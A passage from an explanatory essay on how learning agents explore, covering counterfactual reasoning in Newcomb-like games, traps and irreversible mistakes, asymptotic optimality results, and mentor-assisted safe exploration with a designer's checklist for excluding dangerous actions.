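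*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* says that experiments alone can't settle who is right, because in Newcomb-like problems the payoff of an action depends on which action the agent takes. In each round the agent sees the result of only one action, taken in one way. The post still favours the evidential answer. It argues that if an agent's estimate of what an action would bring differs from its conditional expectation, someone can offer it a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

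But a purely evidential agent fails at Troll Bridge, while a causal agent can pass because its estimate for crossing doesn't have to follow from what it can prove about agents that cross. This blocks the argument at step 2. The post therefore calls for estimates that match conditional expectations in situations that occur but may differ from them in the hypothetical case inside the proof. If the agent would still cross after proving that crossing is bad, the troll would have no reason to blow up the bridge, and the proof would fail. The post does not construct an agent that learns such estimates.

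### Letting others see the trial coming

If unpredictable trials give the wrong answer, the agent could try predictable ones. *Predictable Exploration* considers choosing exploratory rounds with a random source whose output others can predict. In Garrabrant's game, the agent would then get $105 for a foreseen 5 and $10 for a foreseen 10, which is the comparison it needs.

Predictable exploration causes two problems. First, if the agent can also foresee its exploration, it knows in every round which action it will take. The other action then has a probability of zero or close to it, so its conditional expectation is again undefined or unreliable. Second, some opponents exploit a predictable move. An imitator that foresees cooperation also cooperates, and the agent gets 2. A selfish opponent that foresees cooperation defects, and the agent gets 0, so against that opponent the agent would learn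 to defect.

To deal with exploitation, *Predictable Exploration* suggests trying out whole policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Suppose the margin is 0.05. With the payoffs above, an opponent that cooperates with probability q, up to 0.95, gets

1 + q + 2 × 0.05

on average. An opponent that always defects gets 1.1, while one that cooperates 95% of the time gets 2.05. An opponent that understands the policy therefore has a reason to cooperate, and NicerBot then gets 1.9, almost as much as from full cooperation.

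The opponent has to see that its behaviour affects how NicerBot behaves. An exploring agent like Garrabrant's would treat NicerBot's estimate as fixed and defect. A shrewder opponent could defect against NicerBot until the agent tried a more generous policy. If the margin were 0.5, the opponent could cooperate half the time and get a payoff of 2.5, leaving the agent with 1, no more than if both always defected.

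Trying policies is more promising when others learn from what the agent has done. Suppose the predictor in Garrabrant's game uses the share of 5s in the last 100 rounds, and the agent has always taken the 10. A single exploratory 5 brings $5 instead of $10, so it looks like a mistake. But it also adds $1 to the reward in each of the next 100 rounds. If the agent takes the 5 for k rounds in a row, with k up to 100, its average reward in those rounds is

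5 + (k − 1)/2.

This passes $10 at 12 rounds and reaches $54.50 at 100. A designer can also compare how an action does in long blocks and in isolated trials. If it does better in the blocks, others are probably responding to the policy, and the block results are the better guide to what a permanent change would bring. The blocks must be long enough for others to notice the change and respond.

Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners that assign values directly to policies converge to the best policy they consider. This is difficult when there are many policies, and even rock-paper-scissors has infinitely many ways to mix its three moves. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests using a short list of mixtures, such as playing each move one-third of the time, and treating each mixture as an arm of a bandit problem. A patient opponent might still lose on purpose for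 a while to make a bad mixture look good, so a guarantee would have to rule this out.

### Deciding at an earlier stage

*Predictable Exploration* also proposes making exploration unpredictable to the agent but predictable to others. The agent runs its logical inductor briefly and uses the result to choose a policy, with some exploration. It then runs the inductor for much longer and uses the better predictions to carry out that policy.

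Suppose an agent thinks for a million steps and a predictor can follow only the first 1,000. The predictor can't foresee a decision that depends on the last step. But if the agent chooses its policy after 100 steps, the predictor can work out that choice, including whether the agent explores. At step 100 the agent does not yet know what it will choose, so it can still form a sensible expectation for each policy.

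The drawback is that a less informed version of the agent makes the most important decision. Its judgement may be poor if it decides too early, but others can't foresee the result if it decides too late. *Predictable Exploration* recommends the earliest stage at which the agent can decide sensibly, but does not define "sensibly".

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* notes that in later stages, once the agent has reasoned further, it too can tell whether the early stage explored. Some actions then have a probability of zero again, and the agent has no clear way to evaluate them. It could ignore everything it learned after the early stage, but that would waste useful information.

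*FixDT* describes a decision theory that chooses among predictions instead of actions. The agent considers every belief that would come true if held, and adopts the one with the best result. In Garrabrant's game, "I will take the 5" and "I will take the 10" can both be self-fulfilling, so the agent would adopt the first and get $105.

This works if the agent already knows which beliefs are self-fulfilling, but it may be unable to learn this. Suppose that, under one of its hypotheses, the true probability of taking the 5 is always half the probability the agent assigns. If the agent gives this hypothesis enough weight, the only belief that still looks self-fulfilling is a probability of zero, so the agent adopts that belief and takes the 10. Half of zero is zero, so the hypothesis predicts correctly and never loses credibility, and the agent is locked in again, this time to a belief. According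 to *FixDT*, an agent can probably learn the self-fulfilling beliefs that nearby beliefs naturally move towards, but these may be the bad ones.

### Treating an action as evidence

The 2025 paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis of such an *embedded Bayesian agent* describes a whole universe, including the agent. When the agent considers an action, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, and therefore about what other agents will do.

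Suppose this agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. It assigns probability s to facing a copy of itself that will make the same choice. Otherwise, the opponent cooperates half the time. Before deciding, the agent considers itself equally likely to cooperate or defect, whichever opponent it faces. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 1 + s, and defecting 2 − s, so the agent cooperates if s is above 1/2. At s = 0.8, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting.

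The agent cooperates because of its prior belief about similarity, without any exploratory trials, which could even undermine this cooperation. Suppose two copies usually cooperate, and each independently explores at random in 1% of rounds. When one explores by defecting, the other nearly always cooperates, so the defector gets a payoff of 3. An agent that based its conditional expectations on these rounds would learn to defect, just as it did against the imitator.

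To define the agent's best policy, the paper requires a *grain of uncertainty*, which means the agent's model must give a positive probability to every possible history, including those with actions the agent never takes. According to the paper, including one hypothesis in which everything happens uniformly at random is enough. As explained earlier, this kind of condition avoids dividing by zero but doesn't make the agent try anything.

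The example with A and B, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, shows how little the condition guarantees. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses. In the first, it always takes A, and A succeeds 60% of the time. In the second, actions and rewards are all random, so every action succeeds half the time. When the agent considers B, it has to discard the first hypothesis, which rules out taking B. Only the second is left, so it expects 0.5 from B. It expects more than 0.5 from A, so it takes A in every round.

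This agent also meets the paper's other main condition, a *grain of truth*, which requires its beliefs to give enough weight to what really happens. The first hypothesis describes what happens exactly, because the agent always takes A. The paper's convergence theorem therefore applies, and the agent's predictions about its actual future become accurate. But its estimate for B stays at 0.5, although the true value is 0.8.

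The paper's results about groups of agents have the same limit. In repeated games where every agent sees all the moves and knows its own payoffs, embedded agents get arbitrarily close to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, a counterpart of self-confirming equilibrium for agents that treat their own actions as evidence. They need extra conditions to reach an equilibrium that is also best given how the agents are actually related. When agents also have to learn their payoffs, dogmatic beliefs can lock ordinary Bayesian agents into a worse policy, according to the paper, and its guarantees for embedded agents don't require them to explore.

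## Exploring where some mistakes cannot be undone

An exploring agent has to be able to try an action, see a bad result and carry on. A delivery robot that tries a slow street loses a few minutes, but one that drives into a river makes no more deliveries and learns nothing more. A rule that gives every action a minimum probability also gives the robot some chance of driving into the river.

### How a floor adds up to a disaster

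Suppose one action is fatal, meaning that it permanently ends the agent's ability to act or learn. If the agent takes it with probability ε in every round, the chance that it has done so within n rounds is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001, this is about 63% after 1,000 rounds and more than 99% after 5,000. The table compares four schedules, with the last two starting in round 2.

| Probability of the action in round t | Chance of having taken it, if fatal, within 1,000 rounds | Chance of ever taking it, if fatal | Expected tries in 1,000 rounds, if harmless |
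|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 100% | 0.001 |
| 1/t | 99.9% | 100% | 6.5 |
| 1/t² | 50% | 50% | 0.64 |

An agent following any schedule that passes the summation test is certain to take the fatal action eventually. Under the schedule 1/t², half of the agents survive forever, but only because they never try the fatal action.

No intermediate exploration schedule solves the problem, because the amount of evidence and the risk both grow with s, the sum of the probabilities of taking an action at each step. The agent tries the action s times on average if it is harmless, and takes it with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−s) if it is fatal. If s is ten, that probability is at least 99.995%. To keep it at 1%, s can be no more than about 0.01.

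An action that is only sometimes fatal usually takes longer to destroy the agent. If the action in the first row destroys the agent once in 100 tries, the risk is 1% after 1,000 rounds and 63% after 100,000. A floor also leads the agent to combine moves that are harmless on their own but may be dangerous in sequence. With a floor of 1%, a robot makes any given sequence of three moves at least once in a million rounds on average, or about every 12 days if it moves once a second.

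### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a *trap* if reaching it forces regret to grow in proportion to time. In Kosoy's example, action *a* gives a reward of 1 in every round, but taking action *b* once moves the agent to a state where it gets 0 forever. A second environment is the same except that *a* and *b* are swapped.

An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to choose its first action without any evidence. If it starts with a with probability p, it survives the first round with probability p in one environment and 1 − p in the other. So in at least one of them it loses everything at least half the time, no matter how well it learns afterwards. In an ordinary bandit problem a wrong first choice wastes one round, but here the agent can no longer use what it learns from the mistake.

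### Becoming optimal in every environment

One way to judge an agent whose environment may contain traps is to consider only what it can still achieve. The *value* of a policy is the reward it can expect from the agent's current position, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best value available from its current position, with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between these two values goes to zero on average over time. In a two-action bandit problem, the strong version requires the probability of taking the better action to approach 1, while the weak version requires only that the share of rounds in which the agent takes it approach 1.

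This standard is lenient about traps. An agent at the bottom of the river counts as optimal, because no policy does any better from there. Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that meeting it leads to destruction or something close to it. The argument for the strong version runs as follows:

1. Take any plan that lasts a fixed number of rounds and any recognisable situation that keeps coming up. Suppose the agent carries out the plan in that situation only finitely often, say 99 times.
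2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the plan's hundredth use, and then gives the highest possible reward forever. A computer could simulate it, and nothing in the agent's experience tells the two apart.
3. In the second environment, the agent keeps passing up a value of 1. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.
4. So the agent carries out every such plan infinitely often.
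5. If one of these plans destroys the agent with a probability of at least 1% each time, its chance of surviving k uses is at most 0.99ᵏ, which goes to zero.

The agent can avoid destroying itself only if it stops getting opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent *incapacitated*, because an agent that can do much in the real world can normally also find a way to destroy itself.

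The theorem assumes, among other things, that the guarantee must cover every computable environment, including absurd ones in which the hundredth plunge into the river leads to paradise. An agent that rules out such environments in advance can stop plunging, but it has no guarantee if it is wrong. One author wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, and by never testing this he gave up asymptotic optimality.

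Cohen and colleagues also assume that the real environment offers no "heaven", meaning a course of action whose value approaches 1. An agent that already receives nearly the highest possible reward would have no reason to try anything else. The weak version requires the dangerous opportunity to come up in a positive share of rounds, not just infinitely often.

"Incapacitated" is a strong word for what the theorem proves. It also covers a robot whose owner fences off the river after a week, even though that robot can still make deliveries. The theorem also gives no timescale, so destruction could come long after the machine would have worn out anyway. The theorem mainly shows that "optimal in every environment, eventually" is the wrong goal for an agent that can be destroyed. Thompson sampling can free an agent from a dogmatic prior, but a version of it that meets the weak standard carries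 the same danger.

### Assuming there are no traps

Most guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that the agent can always recover. Some assume that it can get from any state to any other, and others that someone resets it after each *episode*, or fixed stretch of rounds. The assumption is reasonable for a news site choosing headlines or a program playing chess. Where it is false, the agent has no protection, because its algorithm treats every untried action as worth trying. Kosoy notes that such algorithms eventually enter every trap they encounter.

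The assumption can also be implicit in how researchers measure regret. Some compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that an agent then counts as successful after a fatal mistake, because every policy does equally badly from there. A fairer test starts the agent and the comparison policy from the same initial state and scores each on the states its own actions lead to.

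The assumption that every mistake can be undone holds during training in a simulator, because the simulation can be restarted after the robot is wrecked. But the robot learns to avoid rivers only if the simulator includes them. Kosoy warns that simulations for spacecraft and surgery may not reflect all the intricacies of the physical world.

### Exploring as a mentor would

An agent can also leave its exploration to a *mentor*, a person or program that already knows how to avoid traps. Cohen and colleagues designed such an agent, called Mentee. It keeps probabilities for hypotheses about its environment and about the mentor's policy. In most rounds it takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the rest it lets the mentor choose, and it does so more often when it expects to learn more from watching.

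Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If it kept handing control to its mentor at some fixed rate, it would gain an infinite amount, so the rate must go to zero. In the long run, Mentee's value is at least what the mentor's policy would achieve from the same position. The proof requires Mentee's hypotheses to include the true environment and the mentor's real policy.

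The phrase "from the same position" again makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds, because a mentor placed in a trap would do no better than Mentee. The method also makes only the exploration safe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself by generalising badly when it acts on its own.

Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares. On average, a fifth of the squares held traps, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 in every later round. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Only Mentee had access to someone who knew the traps,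 so the test measures the benefit of that help and not whether Mentee explores more cleverly.

Kosoy's agent has a stricter rule for acting alone. It keeps a list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and drops those that become too improbable. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take that action in the current state. Otherwise, it lets the advisor choose. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take a best action with at least some minimum probability in every state.

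If the agent looks about H rounds ahead, its regret grows at most like H^(3/4), and the number of rounds it delegates grows at most like H^(1/4). With a horizon 10,000 times as long, the bound on delegated rounds is therefore about ten times as high, and the bound on average regret per round falls to a tenth. The result covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. Kosoy argues that a suitable advisor exists for any task a person can already do, but this argument doesn't cover tasks that nobody can do safely yet.

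### When every situation is new

A robot outdoors never sees the same scene twice, so it has to decide whether the mentor's past choices apply to a new scene. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is about as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there. If the robot is in situation x and copies the mentor's action from situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the chance under the mentor's choice for x by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

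This assumption alone isn't enough. They prove that if an agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds, there are problems in which it is almost sure to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help in the other sections. The wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It is wrong in about 450,000 rounds, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe in all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

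The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary way. It combines a standard learning algorithm with a check. Before taking the action the algorithm proposes, the agent measures how far the current situation is from the nearest earlier one in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks for help again. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the check keeps each one small. As the planned run gets longer, both the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help and its *total* extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero. A falling average risk would not be enough, because a million rounds with a risk of 1 in 100,000 each would almost certainly include a catastrophe.

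Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the method to agents that must also earn rewards. Regret and the number of questions grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent asks in about 3% of a million rounds with one measurement, and in about half of the rounds with ten. The method also needs a perfect measure of distance, and they say it is not ready for practical use.

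### Learning from runs that did not happen

An agent can also explore by letting a simulated copy take the risk. Commenting on the post written with abramdemski, Garrabrant noted that an exploring agent without a reset button will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. Garrabrant suggested an agent that has a source of randomness and can simulate what would have happened if the draw had come out differently.

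Such an agent could decide at random, once for its whole life, whether to explore. With probability 0.001 it becomes an explorer. Otherwise it never explores, and learns by simulating the life it would have had as an explorer. Its total risk of dying from exploration is then at most 0.1%. For an agent that makes a new draw with the same probability every round, that limit rises to 63% after 1,000 rounds.

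Exploring in simulation works only if the simulation gets the consequences right. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent knows the rules and only has to work out what follows from them. A doctor can't simulate giving patients an untested drug, because nobody knows yet how it affects them.

Garrabrant worries that the environment may also learn from the other runs. For example, an overseer who can run the same simulation might shut down any agent whose exploring version would damage the building. The real agent would then be shut down for something only its simulated version did, so it could no longer judge an action solely by the run in which it takes that action.

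### Leaving some actions untried

The remaining option is never to try the action, and to accept that it might have been the best one. If the action was safe and better, the agent loses Δ per round, as it does in ordinary lock-in.

A Bayesian agent may accept this without being told to, as the seller in the pricing example did when giving up on price B. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, because an agent that must keep trying everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

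An agent's own rewards can be a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable. Suppose action A pays 0.6 per round, and an untried action C either pays 0.8 per round or immediately ends all rewards. If q is the chance that C is fatal, trying C is worth more than staying with A when (1 − q) · 0.8 is above 0.6, so a reward-maximising agent accepts up to a 25% risk of destruction. If the disaster would also do other people harm equal to a million units of reward, and the agent looks about 1,000 rounds ahead, counting that harm lowers the acceptable risk to about 1 in 5,000. The designer has to include the harm in the calculation, because the agent can't learn it from experience.

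An agent without a mentor can also decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies bandit problems in which a single action can cause an arbitrarily large loss. It proves limits on what caution can achieve, and gives a cautious algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time when situations come from a fixed distribution. Declining to act is an option only where doing nothing is safe, as it is for a trading program that skips a trade but not for an autopilot in flight.

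### Deciding what to exclude

A designer can sort the actions before setting a floor:

1. **Ask whether someone could undo the worst plausible result.** A backup, a spare part or a refund may be enough, provided that somebody notices the damage in time. Such actions can have an ordinary floor. Judge each action in each situation, since braking is harmless on an empty road and dangerous in front of a lorry. Check short sequences too.
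2. **Exclude the rest completely.** A low score is not enough, because softmax policies and UCB1 can still return to a low-scoring action. Take the excluded actions off the agent's list before it calculates anything.
3. **Readmit an action only on evidence that the agent didn't have to risk itself to get.** Good sources are a trusted mentor who takes the action in similar situations, tests on a copy that someone can reset, and records from other machines, including those that were lost. Let the mentor choose the action where possible, and don't rely on a veto. Cohen and colleagues warn that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and fail to recognise the danger when the agent starts on it.
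4. **Match the evidence to the planned use.** If an action has caused no disaster in N independent uses, the risk per use is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For ten tries with a total risk below 1%, N has to be about 3,000.
5. **Use the permitted tries deliberately.** Make them when the result could change a decision and help is at hand, instead of leaving them to a random floor. Stop when the risk budget runs out.

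The designer may still exclude an action that is safe and better than the others. The agent can never discover this mistake from its own record, just as it could never refute a dogmatic prior that way. Only outside evidence can correct it, so it makes sense to keep a list of excluded actions and review it when new evidence comes in. The designer may also allow a fatal action because the mentor was wrong, the simulator left something out, or the new situation only looked like the old ones. There may be no evidence of this second mistake until the disaster happens.
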